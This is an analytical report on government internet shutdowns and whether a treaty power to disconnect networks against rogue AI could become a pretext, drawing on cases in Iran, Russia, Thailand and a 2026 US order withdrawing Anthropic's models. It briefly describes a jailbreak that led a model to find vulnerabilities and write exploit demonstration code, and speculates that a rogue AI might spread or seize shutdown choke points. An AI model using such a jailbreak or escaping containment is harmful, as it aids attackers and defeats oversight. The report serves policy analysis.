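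Most elections pass without a national shutdown. The 1.6% figure is an average across many countries, including democracies that have never had one, and the risk in a country like Uganda is much higher.

The comparison with spontaneous outages is useful for judging claims about rogue AI. Cable breaks don't become significantly more common when people vote, and there is little reason to expect that rogue AI incidents would. In a country that votes on one day a year, about one genuine AI emergency in 365 would fall on polling day by chance. Repeated government reports of rogue AIs during elections would therefore be strong evidence of a pretext. A single report would be weaker evidence, because somebody might use an AI system to disrupt a vote.

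Deliberate shutdowns also tend to follow a schedule, with 74.2% beginning exactly on the hour in local time. The share that began exactly one, two, three or four days after the previous one in the same country was 67.7%, compared with 0.17% for spontaneous outages. The median shutdown lasted 5.5 hours, while the median spontaneous outage lasted 2 hours. However, Myanmar, Syria and Iraq account for 143 of the 182 shutdowns in this part of the analysis, so the timings largely reflect the habits of three governments.

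A punctual start to an outage would show that somebody ordered it, which could help refute officials who blame a broken cable. It wouldn't distinguish a real AI emergency from a false one, since officials would order the shutdown in both cases. Regular gaps in the shutdown might, because a rogue AI could spread during the day if a government cut the internet every night and restored it every morning.

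### Which governments cut access

Governments that shut down the internet nationwide tend to be authoritarian. Bischof and colleagues compared countries year by year using V-Dem's index of liberal democracy, which runs from 0 to 1. The median score was 0.151 for countries with a national shutdown that year, 0.279 for those with only spontaneous outages, and 0.465 for those with neither. No country had a national shutdown in a year when it scored above 0.481. The index is less useful for distinguishing shutdowns from spontaneous outages, because authoritarian countries are often poor and have fragile networks. The result also does not cover local shutdowns, about 85% of which took place in India, an electoral democracy.

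State ownership of internet providers may also affect whether governments shut down the internet. Freyburg and Garbe (2018), in *Blocking the Bottleneck*, studied all 33 national elections in mainland sub-Saharan Africa and Madagascar from 2014 to 2016 for which they had ownership data. Governments cut or restricted access during ten of them. For each election, the researchers recorded whether the state owned a majority of at least one provider, whether the government was an autocracy, and whether people outside the government had committed election violence. They looked for combinations of these conditions that always went with a shutdown.

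The ten elections with shutdowns fell into two groups. In six, an autocratic government owned a majority of at least one internet provider. In the other four, the state had no majority stake, but the election was violent. Of the 23 elections without a shutdown, 14 took place in democracies with a state-owned provider, and nine had neither a state-owned provider nor significant violence.

The perfect fit between these results and the data is less impressive than it sounds, because three yes-or-no conditions give eight possible combinations for only 33 elections, and the researchers looked for a pattern in the same cases they used to support it. Their codings also suggest that regime type matters much more than state ownership of a provider. Shutdowns accompanied nine of 11 elections in autocracies and one of 22 in democracies, while the rate was almost the same with a state-owned provider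 (six of 20) as without one (four of 13).

Provider ownership seems to make a difference only within autocracies. All six autocracies with a state-owned provider restricted access, compared with three of the five without one, but that difference could easily be chance. The article also contains a labelling error. Its table of codings marks Ghana as having had a shutdown, while its results list Ghana among the countries without one. The totals are the same in both.

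A government may not need to own internet providers to make them block services. During Uganda's 2016 election, the state had no majority stake in any provider, but the major providers still blocked social media when it told them to. Vodafone Uganda, whose main owners were British and Dutch, reportedly kept its connections working. Freyburg and Garbe suggest that companies may be more willing to comply if their investors come from authoritarian countries or they have ambitious plans to expand. If so, a treaty that authorised disconnection could make companies like Vodafone more likely to comply, because it would weaken their grounds for refusing.

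Bischof and colleagues found clearer signs that ownership matters. Among countries with state-owned providers, shutdowns were more common where those providers controlled a larger share of the country's internet addresses. They did not find the same relationship for spontaneous outages. Their study covers more countries, but it too shows only a correlation, since governments that want control over communications may both keep ownership of operators and order more shutdowns.

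Other research makes it less clear that autocracies are the main risk. In *Communications Breakdowns*, a University of Georgia master's thesis, Lavelle modelled the number of shutdowns in each country and found that large protests led to shutdowns in hybrid regimes, which combine democratic and autocratic features. These governments allow enough opposition for protests to grow but can still order operators to disconnect people. Many also answer to courts and voters, so a new legal justification for shutdowns might matter most to them.

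### Whether shutdowns spread between neighbours

A provision might also encourage shutdowns in neighbouring countries by example. Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre examined countries with no earlier shutdown in their dataset. In a given year from 2020 to 2025, such a country had a 9.5% chance of a first shutdown if a country with which it shared a land border had one the year before, and about a 1.0% chance otherwise.

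This is a large difference, but it doesn't prove that governments copy one another. Neighbouring countries often share wars and economic crises and have similar political systems, and the analysis does not adjust for any of these. An island state such as Iceland has no land neighbours, but it differs from Chad in many other ways.

Exam shutdowns more strongly suggest that governments copy one another. They have spread to more countries over time, mostly in the Middle East and North Africa, even though students can also cheat by ordinary phone calls. If one government cut the internet to contain an AI and other countries accepted its explanation, neighbouring governments might use the same explanation. But no one can estimate the size of that effect from the existing data.

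### How many rogue-AI claims would be genuine

Even a rare lie can outnumber the truth if the real event is rarer still. Suppose that each year governments falsely blamed a rogue AI for 2% of 313 shutdowns, or about 6.3 shutdowns. Suppose also that real rogue-AI emergencies led to one more shutdown every ten years, or 0.1 a year. Both inputs are invented for the example. The share of claims that were genuine would be:

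0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 6.3) ≈ 1.6%

If there were one genuine case a year instead, the share would be 1 ÷ (1 + 6.3), or about 14%. Either way, a judge who knew only that a government had cited a rogue AI should assume the claim was probably false.

However, the result depends heavily on what counts as one case. A rogue AI that spread around the world might lead many governments to cut their networks at once. If one such emergency per decade caused 30 genuine shutdowns, the average would be three a year, and the genuine share would rise to about 32%. Because those 30 would happen together, most claims might be true during the emergency, but almost all would be false in the other nine years.

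Evidence about a particular case can change the odds further. Suppose independent experts examined every claim, confirming 80% of the genuine ones and mistakenly confirming 5% of the false ones (these numbers are also invented). A confirmed claim would then have about a 20% chance of being real if there were one genuine case a decade, and about a 72% chance if there were one a year. An expert check would therefore help greatly, but if genuine cases were very rare, even a fairly good check would mostly confirm false alarms.

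The 6.3 false claims would include honest mistakes as well as pretexts. Officials might mistake an ordinary cyberattack for a rogue AI, and RAND's exercise suggests that they would feel pressure to act before they knew which it was.

### Why this doesn't show how many shutdowns would be added

The genuine share is a measure of how far to trust a claim about rogue AI, not of whether the provision caused any shutdowns. If governments would have ordered all six or so of the falsely justified shutdowns anyway, citing national security, the world would have had about 313 shutdowns with or without the provision. If they would have ordered none of them, it would have had about 307 without the provision. In both cases, 1.6% of the claims would be genuine.

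Six extra shutdowns would also not stand out from the ordinary year-to-year changes in the annual totals. Access Now's count rose by 15 from 2023 to 2024 and by nine the year after, and the organisation is still revising its figures.

Researchers would have a better chance of telling whether a rogue-AI provision leads to more shutdowns or only relabels them if they compared countries that had adopted one with similar countries that had not, before and after the change. They could look at the same kind of occasion, such as a disputed election, and use Access Now's separate columns for cause and justification. If governments were only relabelling shutdowns, AI would appear more often as a justification while the number of election shutdowns stayed the same. If the provision led to more shutdowns, governments would cut the internet during elections when they would previously have left it on.

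Even this comparison could mislead, because the governments keenest to adopt the provision might already have been planning more shutdowns. A court case could give a clearer answer. If judges stopped a government from cutting the internet on national security grounds, but later allowed the same government to do so in similar circumstances because it cited a rogue AI, the provision would very probably have enabled a shutdown that the courts would otherwise have blocked.

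## Shutdowns that governments blamed on a technical or security threat

The threat was real in most of the recent shutdowns that resemble a rogue-AI emergency. Hackers were attacking Iranian banks, Ukrainian drones were striking Russian airbases, and criminal gangs were running scam centres just across Thailand's border. Proof of a danger therefore doesn't rule out a pretext. The length of a shutdown, its exemptions and its chances of working are better evidence of whether it is one.

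### Iran's wartime shutdown of June 2025

Iran's shutdown in June 2025 is probably the closest precedent, because officials said they were defending computer systems against attacks that spread over networks. The war with Israel began on 13 June, according to ProPublica, and Iranian telecoms officials announced temporary restrictions the same day. They said they wanted to prevent misuse by the Israeli military and stop disinformation (Combs, 2025).

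Iran also faced real cyberattacks. SecurityWeek reported that a pro-Israel hacker group called Predatory Sparrow claimed to have erased data at the state-owned Bank Sepah, and that the attack briefly disrupted fuel and payment systems. About a day later, the group took more than $90 million from Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange (Weiss, 2025, *Pro-Israel group hacks Iranian crypto exchange for $90 million*). A government spokeswoman cited the attacks on the banks and the exchange as reasons for the internet restrictions, and said that many enemy drones were controlled over the internet (Security Affairs, *Iran confirmed it shut down internet to protect the country against cyberattacks*).

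The Internet Society reports that the near-total shutdown lasted from 18 to 21 June and that full service returned on 25 June, just after a ceasefire. Some monitors date the blackout a day or two earlier. IODA's *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* reports that authorities left Iran's routes to the outside world largely in place and filtered traffic at the border, so that approved users could still connect.

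The shutdown's value against drones is doubtful. Filterwatch's *Iran's Digital Clampdown* (2025) reports that Ehsan Chitsaz, a deputy communications minister, wrote on Instagram that a drone shot down in Qom had carried a satellite modem and did not need Iran's internet. Other drones may have worked differently, but the government published no evidence that they used the internet. It could also jam GPS signals, a narrower measure that the communications minister acknowledged using to stop Israeli drones, according to Deccan Herald.

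The shutdown did not stop hackers from attacking banks either, according to experts whom Filterwatch cites. It also kept Iranian data centres from downloading software updates and monitoring their servers properly, which may have made them easier to attack. Backups seem to have helped more. Pasargad Bank already had a suitcase-sized data centre and used it to restore limited services by 19 June, according to Iran International's *Wartime cyberattack wiped data from two major Iranian banks, expert says*. Bank Sepah had not installed one and stayed offline longer.

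The shutdown did briefly keep most hostile traffic inside Iran. During the war, attacks from Iranian networks on other countries had risen by as much as 1,200%, according to Cloudflare data that Filterwatch analysed. They almost stopped from 17 to 19 June, but surged again from 20 June, as connections returned, because nobody had dealt with their source. This supports Vermeer's view that a shutdown could contain a rogue AI but not remove it.

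On 25 June, the head of the state company that runs Iran's international connections said that attempts to overwhelm the country's systems with traffic had intensified. When users complained about continuing restrictions, he replied that the restrictions had nothing to do with the attacks and that the responsible authorities should explain the real reasons.

The blackout followed an invasion of Iranian airspace and serious attacks on banks. Iran would probably not have cut the country off from the internet that week without them, so the security threat was not purely a pretext, even if officials also welcomed the control the blackout gave them. Filterwatch concludes that the government's underlying aim was to suppress information, which may well explain the restrictions that remained after the ceasefire.

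Equipment for shutting down a network can also become a target. Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that they had penetrated the internet choke points Iran installed to impose blackouts and used them as one of many sources for tracking Iranian leaders. If a treaty obliged states to build similar choke points for use against rogue AI, a capable AI system might try to take them over.

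### Iran's protest blackout and the 88 days that followed

Iran's blackout of 8 January 2026 began more than a week after protests broke out over the collapsing currency, according to CPJ's *Iran’s internet blackout tightens information chokehold amid spreading protests* (2026). Foreign minister Abbas Araghchi said the government blocked the internet when "terrorist operations coordinated from abroad" began, TASS's *Iran shuts down internet to foil foreign-orchestrated terrorist operations* (2026) reports. By 12 February, a rights group had confirmed that 7,002 people were killed, including some members of the security forces, and was investigating more than 11,000 other cases, Rosson and Anthonio report.

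The scope of the blackout doesn't fit Araghchi's explanation well. In June 2025, while foreign hackers were attacking, Iran kept its domestic network running. In January, according to IODA, it shut down that network too, along with approved SIM cards that had worked throughout the war. If foreigners were directing the violence, the obvious response would have been to cut international links. Shutting down the domestic network mainly stopped Iranians from contacting one another. IODA also cites another group's view that the authorities rushed, so they may have cut more than they intended.

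Iran's past behaviour is stronger evidence of a pretext. The government imposed a near-complete shutdown for about five days during protests in November 2019. During the 2022 protests, it cut mobile networks every night for around two weeks but left fixed lines on, which limited the economic damage. Given this record, it would very probably have cut access in January 2026 even without a foreign plot.

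Connections had partly returned by February. When Israel and the United States attacked on 28 February, Iran's government cut connections again, citing espionage, surveillance and cyberattacks, according to Ynetnews. The monitoring group NetBlocks measured 2,093 hours of near-total isolation and called it the longest nationwide shutdown in modern history, as reported in Miami Herald's *Iran's Internet restored for some after 88 days of blackout*. More than half of the shutdown came after a ceasefire took effect on 8 April.

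Internet access in Iran had partly recovered from the shutdown during the January protests, and the new shutdown began on the day of the attack. Clionadh Raleigh, who heads the conflict monitor ACLED, therefore goes too far in denying that the war caused the blackout and arguing, in *Why has Iran lifted the internet blackout now?* (Raleigh, 2026), that it had been in place since the protests. But the war did not make a total blackout unavoidable. NetBlocks told SBS that no other conflict, including the one in Ukraine, was known to have put a whole country offline in this way.

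The exemptions also cast doubt on the security explanation. In March, the government's spokeswoman said it was allowing access only to those who could "get the voice out", a group that included senior officials, state-linked figures and news agencies. A plan to protect computer systems would have put hospitals, banks and network engineers first. Mobile operators also offered Internet Pro, a service that let approved customers past the national firewall, according to Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026).

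A political committee voted nine to two on 25 May to end the shutdown, and reconnection began the next day. A court then tried to suspend the committee, and a legal expert on state television argued that only the Supreme Leader could authorise full restoration. The public dispute that Filterwatch describes was mostly about who had the authority to reconnect the country, not whether hackers still threatened it. In a survey that a presidential aide published, only 8.2% of respondents wanted to keep the restrictions as they were.

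The communications minister said about 500 "communications sites" had come under attack during the war. Filterwatch takes him to mean cyberattacks and asks what the shutdown had protected. But he may have meant physical sites such as masts, in which case his remark is weak evidence about hacking.

Access was only partly restored when the shutdown ended. By 28 May, some monitors put network capacity at 86% of its earlier level, but international traffic had reached only about 60%. Iran had reopened its connections but kept them slow, so an inspector who checked only whether networks were reachable would have greatly overstated how far service had recovered for users. A month after reconnection, Instagram and TikTok were still extremely difficult to reach, even with tools for evading blocks, according to *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026).

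### Russia's shutdowns against drones

Russia's wave of mobile shutdowns began in May 2025, as Moscow prepared for its Victory Day parade. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov confirmed that the authorities were restricting mobile internet because of Ukrainian drones, and said they would do so "as needed", according to Value the Markets' *Disruptions of cellphone internet links in Russia are spreading*. On 1 June, Ukraine launched Operation Spiderweb, in which drones hidden in containers on trucks struck airbases deep inside Russia. Meduza (2025) reported that operators guided the drones over mobile networks. So the threat was real, and at least some of the drones used the service that Russia was cutting.

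The shutdowns often did not coincide with drone attacks. The Insider's *Russia shut down mobile internet 200 times in May and June* compares reports of drones with shutdowns recorded by Na Svyazi, a Russian project that collects and verifies users' complaints. Of 200 shutdowns between 1 May and 18 June 2025, 78 coincided with drone attacks. In 26 regions, people lost mobile internet although no drones were reported there.

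The other 122 shutdowns were not necessarily pretexts. Officials may have cut the internet after a warning about drones that never arrived, and some failed attacks might not have made the news. Shutdowns are more suspect in regions where the authorities had never declared a drone threat, and Na Svyazi observed some of these too (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025).

A region's distance from the front is weaker evidence of a pretext than it seems. The governor of Kamchatka, on Russia's Pacific coast, restricted mobile internet to protect military sites from drones, although the region is 7,500 kilometres from Ukraine. The Ukrainian news agency UNN's *Russia massively restricts mobile internet across the country, citing security* treats this as cover for controlling information. But Ukraine's Spiderweb operation had used trucks to carry drones to within range of a bomber base in Siberia, so the governor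 had some reason to worry about an attack.

The way service was cut raises more doubt about the drone explanation. In June, operators in the same region often lost service one after another over several days, according to The Insider, which suggests that the authorities may have been testing equipment for controlling traffic. A drone using a different operator's network could have stayed connected. By July, The Insider was reporting that shutdowns in several regions had disrupted wired internet too. A drone in flight can't use a wired connection, although a person steering it from inside Russia could.

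Experts disagree about whether the shutdowns worked. Sergei Tovkach, who runs a Russian drone company, told The Insider that Ukrainian drones had stopped hitting their targets, but a Ukrainian monitoring group counted 11 successful strikes in April, 21 in May and 15 in the first 18 days of June. Nobody knows how many there would have been without the shutdowns, and both sides have reasons to slant their claims. Tovkach also said that operators could cut off only the drones. If he is right, the general shutdowns were unnecessary.

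During Russia's mobile internet shutdowns, some mothers could no longer remotely monitor their diabetic children's blood glucose, according to The Star's *Frustrations grow in Russia over cellphone Internet outages that disrupt daily life* (2025). A Russian internet freedom group estimated the economic losses for July 2025 alone at nearly 26 billion roubles, or about $290 million, The Record's *Russia’s mobile internet shutdowns hit record high amid Ukrainian drone attacks* reports.

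An official in Dagestan told The Insider that the fight against drones could serve as a pretext for moving Russians from foreign messaging apps to a Russian one. By March 2026, Russia was blocking 11 platforms nationwide, including WhatsApp, Telegram and YouTube, according to Rosson and Anthonio. These blocks are hard to explain as a defence against drones, but they don't prove that every mobile shutdown had the same purpose. Many authorities ordered shutdowns with little coordination, so some governors may have feared an attack, while others may have copied Moscow or seen a chance to silence critics.

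### Why Russian monitors count thousands

Na Svyazi counted 11,900 mobile shutdowns in Russia in 2025 (Goble, 2026, *Mobile Internet Switched Off across Russia Almost 12,000 Times in 2025*), whereas Access Now's figure is 19.

Most of the gap probably comes from how the two groups count. Na Svyazi counts by region and by day, so a region that loses mobile internet on 200 days adds 200 to the total. United24 Media reported that Nizhny Novgorod had 202 such days, the most of any region. Access Now would usually treat those days as one shutdown. Almost all of Na Svyazi's total dates from May onwards, when an average of about 49 regions had a shutdown each day.

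Access Now is also still checking many of the Russian reports, so its figure will probably rise, but it would remain far below Na Svyazi's even if every report proved accurate. Kolomychenko (2025) writes that Russia's roughly 2,000 shutdowns a month exceeded the total for the rest of the world in 2024. This seems to compare Na Svyazi's regional tally with a count of separate decisions, which exaggerates a difference that is large anyway.

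### Thailand's attempt to cut off scam centres

On 5 February 2025, Thailand cut off electricity, internet and fuel to five places in Myanmar where criminal gangs ran scam centres. The gangs had defrauded more than 557,500 people, according to Khaosod English's *Thailand Strikes Back with Power Cut to Myanmar Border Scam Networks* (2025), and they held many of their workers captive. Few people doubted that the threat Thailand cited was real.

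The gangs were better prepared than their neighbours. Radio Free Asia's *Thailand cuts power to Myanmar’s scam centers in anti-crime push* (2025) reports that the lights were on in Shwe Kokko, a well-known scam hub, the same day because its occupants had started generators. In nearby Myawaddy, households, hospitals and businesses suffered, according to The Nation's *Myawaddy in chaos after Thailand cuts power to Myanmar scam towns* (2025). Rosson and Anthonio found that the scam centres also connected through Starlink and sold electricity to local people at a large markup.

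As Thailand's cuts continued, one Thai mobile service stopped working in the border town of Phaya Thonzu on 21 February, and residents expected two more to stop within days, according to Bo Bo Myint (2025), in *Thailand cuts internet connection in Phaya Thonezu on Feb 21*.

The measures cut electricity use in Shwe Kokko by 40%, and a Thai security source said the aim was to force Myanmar to act against the gangs (Asia News Network, *Will Thailand successfully end call-centre gangs after utility cuts?*, 2025). About 7,000 people later left the centres in a joint operation by the two countries. But specialists in human trafficking questioned how much the blackouts had contributed (Root, *Portable internet helps Asia scam centres bypass blackouts*, 2025).

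Thailand's government had other motives besides stopping scams. *Thailand cuts power, fuel and internet supply to parts of Myanmar* (Asia News Network, 2025) reports that the scam centres had frightened off Chinese tourists, and that interior minister Anutin Charnvirakul said "no one can blame Thailand" any longer for supporting illegal acts. He conceded that the gangs might find other supplies. A government facing a rogue AI might feel similar pressure to disconnect something, even if its engineers doubted that it would help.

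SpaceX later took a narrower step by disabling more than 2,500 Starlink devices at the scam centres, according to Frontier Myanmar's *SpaceX cuts off 2,500 Starlink devices at Myanmar scam centres*. This cut off the gangs' own equipment without affecting the town's other connections. It was much closer to suspending an AI system's users than to disconnecting a region. Identifying the right devices mattered because medical volunteers and journalists in Myanmar also relied on Starlink, as Prachatai English notes.

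Thai authorities cited cybercrime again in June 2025, when they ordered internet providers to stop serving Cambodia. This time the two countries were in a tense border dispute. Cambodia also blocked internet service from Thailand that month, after Thai officials warned that they might cut it. Scam centres do operate in Cambodia, but Thailand may well have been using a familiar justification to put pressure on a rival.

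### Exam shutdowns

Iraq has shut down the internet during school exams every year since 2016. In 2025, people lost access for about two hours a day throughout the exam periods. The authorities say they want to stop cheating, and the shutdowns follow the exam timetable, so there is little reason to suspect a hidden motive.

Exam shutdowns disconnect a whole country to control some of its pupils. Rosson and Anthonio call them inherently disproportionate, and the narrower measures other governments use support that view. Algeria and Jordan block messaging apps during exams, and Kenya has blocked Telegram for three years running. These blocks also affect millions of people who are not taking an exam, but they leave most of the internet available.

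Exam shutdowns can continue through war and revolution. Syria continued its national exam shutdowns in 2025 after the fall of the Assad government, which had started them. Sudan cut mobile internet nationwide for part of its exam period in July, during a civil war in which people needed their phones to find safety and aid.

Shutdowns under a rogue-AI power could become routine in the same way, even if officials issued every order in good faith. They might, for example, disconnect a region whenever a large AI system behaved strangely. The proportionality test matters because a court that asked only whether the government was honest would miss this problem.

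### Whether officials have blamed AI

Rosson and Anthonio describe no 2025 shutdown that officials blamed on an AI attack or AI-generated content. This is limited evidence, because they describe only some of that year's shutdowns in detail, and a government attacked by AI agents might just call it a cyberattack.

In March 2025, Papua New Guinea's government blocked Facebook for two days, citing misinformation and pornography. The police minister acted under a 2024 national security law meant for fighting terrorism and cybercrime. Critics suspected that the block was an attempt to suppress dissent and a test for future shutdowns. It coincided with the prime minister's scheduled appearance in a corruption case.

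The minister could have justified the same block by citing AI-generated misinformation. Governments may see little need to mention AI, since "misinformation" already covers fake videos and automated posts. They might start to mention it if an international agreement gave the term "AI" legal weight.

### Telling a pretext from a mixed motive

Several kinds of evidence can suggest a pretext, but an honest government might have an answer to each.

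| Evidence of a pretext | Example | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The government gave the same order before, without the threat | Iran's shutdowns during earlier protests | A real danger can strike a government with a bad record |
| The shutdown continues after the danger eases | Iran's 48 days offline after the April 2026 ceasefire | Hackers may continue after the fighting stops |
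| Exemptions favour the government's supporters | Iran's access for people who could speak for it | Officials need to communicate during a war |
| The method misses the stated threat | Wired internet cuts in Russia | Attackers may use more than one route |
| Officials contradict one another | Iran's satellite-linked drone | Agencies may have different information |

A government's past behaviour deserves the most weight because it is the best guide to what the government would have done without the threat. On that basis, Iran's stated reason for its January 2026 blackout was very probably a pretext. The 88-day shutdown is harder to judge as a whole. Its first weeks were a response to a real attack, but the danger became a weaker explanation as the ceasefire continued.

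A shutdown's failure to stop the threat is, by itself, weak evidence that the threat was a pretext. Thailand's measures did limited damage to the gangs, yet the government plainly wanted to be seen acting against them. Officials may also overestimate what a shutdown can do, especially in the first days. The failure is stronger evidence if officials learn that a measure isn't working and extend it anyway.

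In an AI emergency, some of this evidence would be missing, because there would be no ceasefire to mark the end of the danger and no wreckage for an engineer to examine. Outsiders might still see hostile traffic leaving the country, as Cloudflare did in Iran, unless the AI was hiding or the shutdown had already stopped the traffic. The order's exemptions would be easier to check, starting with whether it cut off data centres as well as people's phones.

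## How governments have restricted AI services so far

Several governments have already restricted AI services, and in June 2026 a US order cut off two models for users around the world. The governments acted over hacking risks, a contract dispute, insults to a president, sexual images and data protection. None was responding to a rogue AI, but the cases show how officials use power over AI companies. In one case, a judge found that the government's security reasons appeared to be a pretext.

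### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter telling it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

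Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. This cut off American citizens too, though on paper the order didn't restrict them. Anthropic's older models stayed available. The Spectator Australia's *America’s Anthropic blackout won’t make the world safer* (2026) describes a researcher in London, a developer in Tokyo and a company in Berlin losing access at once.

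The government was worried about a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration used export law only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

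Anthropic disputed almost all of this. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It also wrote that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. Anthropic later reported that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the order did little to hinder hackers, who could have used another model.

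The company had a commercial interest in reaching that result, but it also reported that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had examined the safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

### Whether chatting with a model is an export

Export controls let the US government require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. The Commerce Department can impose this requirement on a single company by sending it a private "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and needs no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but never as broadly as in the Anthropic directive.

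Bloomberg published the letter four days after Anthropic received it. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order covered foreign nationals of every country, and the letter didn't specify which military intelligence uses the models would serve. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

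The main legal doubt is whether a foreigner who types a question into a chatbot has received an export. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But the Commerce Department stated in 2016 that being able to access technology doesn't count as a release, because potential access doesn't reveal the technology. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. A chatbot user receives an answer and never sees the model's weights or source code.

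The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can train a copy of a model on its answers to enough questions, a method called distillation. Anthropic itself has warned about Chinese companies doing this. The reply is weak, according to Harvard Law Review, because the rules on releases to foreigners exclude compiled software, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. The House of Representatives also acted as if the law had a gap when it passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access.

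Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later, before a court had to settle the question.

### How the order ended

On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026), described in the department's letter as "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day, 19 days after withdrawing it.

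By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also rejected more harmless requests during routine programming, which the company said it would keep working to reduce. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to powerful new models, share information about jailbreaks quickly and devote computing power to government testing. DW reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter tied lifting the controls to commitments by the company. He wrote on X that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

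These commitments may well improve security, but a government that can withdraw a company's best product overnight has strong leverage to ask for other things. Bove points out that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public under the threat of another shutdown. An official could use the same leverage to influence how a model answers political questions, without issuing a second order.

### Rozenshtein's argument about standards

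The most influential criticism of the order was *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published in Lawfare three days after the letter arrived. Its author, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, nonetheless argues that export law gave the government at least a plausible basis for acting. Controlling the weights fits the law best, but because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, such a control would mainly have affected the company's foreign employees. Some of the model's answers might also count as controlled technology if they contained information necessary for building cyberweapons. Banning all foreign use would need the further justification that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop those answers, which the two sides disputed.

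The June procedure did not specify how serious a jailbreak must be before officials withdraw a model, who checks the evidence, or what a company must do to get the model back. So the government could act on contested facts without meeting any published test. Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless" and wants Congress to decide whether powerful models should need a licence and, if so, by what standards and process.

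Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued earlier that month that the government should be able to block dangerous models. He wanted third-party assessment and protection against political favouritism. The company and its critics in government therefore disagreed more about how officials should use such a power than about whether it should exist.

War on the Rocks reaches a similar conclusion to Rozenshtein's without assuming the government was wrong about the jailbreak. It argues that even sound evidence needs a trusted and standardised evaluation process. An analysis from the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that the order breaches the rule of law, which requires people to know in advance the rules that apply to them. The R Street Institute, which also favours free markets, asks whether the government now has a kill switch for every AI laboratory whenever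 someone finds a flaw, since all software has flaws.

The Commerce Department's action can reasonably be defended. If officials sincerely believed that a jailbreak would help attackers do serious harm, they couldn't spend months consulting on a rule. They also had no accepted scale for measuring a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic conceded that the industry had never agreed on one, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Their draft would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it and how easily they could find it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would have scored very low on what it added to existing tools.

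Harvard Law Review's analysis casts doubt on the first half of Rozenshtein's argument, because a government cannot lawfully apply export controls to something that isn't an export. This made little practical difference, since Anthropic complied within hours and any judge would have needed time to hear the case. The order took the models offline for nearly three weeks, though it may have been unlawful.

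### Was the June order a pretext?

There are several reasons to suspect the government's motives. Rozenshtein writes that it reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Just Security found it unclear why officials had singled out Anthropic, and noted speculation that this was connected to the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. War on the Rocks writes that an objective observer could reasonably see personal animosity as a factor.

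Other facts suggest that the government was not trying to ruin Anthropic. The complaint originated with Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that had little to gain from the withdrawal of the company's best models. According to Sacks, the government first asked for a fix. It also lifted the controls once Anthropic had improved its safeguards, when it could have kept them in place.

The jailbreak was a pretext only if the government was ready to withdraw Fable even if Amazon had found nothing. That seems unlikely, at least on that date. It seems more likely that the jailbreak was a real cause, but that officials would have been more lenient if the same report had been about a friendlier company. In that case their motives were mixed, and only internal documents could show how much each one contributed.

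### The Pentagon's attempt to exclude Anthropic

Such documents did emerge in the earlier dispute. In autumn 2025, the Defence Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth said that if the company did not drop them by 27 February 2026, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for adversaries who might sabotage government technology. He also raised the possibility of declaring Anthropic essential to national security and forcing it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

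Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed within days and was the first that any administration had applied to an American company.

Judge Rita Lin suspended these measures on 26 March. In her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she found that they were probably unlawful and that punishing Anthropic for its public criticism was "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". She reasoned that if the military feared for its chain of command, it could stop using Claude. According to a court brief by Anthropic (2026), the government appealed within a week to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

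In her final ruling of 27 August, she found that the government had retaliated illegally, whereas earlier she had found only that it probably had. She added that the government's stated reasons "appear pretextual" (US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026)). Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have taken the same measures without any wish to retaliate, not just that it could have. This is very close to the test for a pretext in a shutdown case, except that here the burden of proof fell on the government.

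Judge Lin relied on several kinds of evidence:

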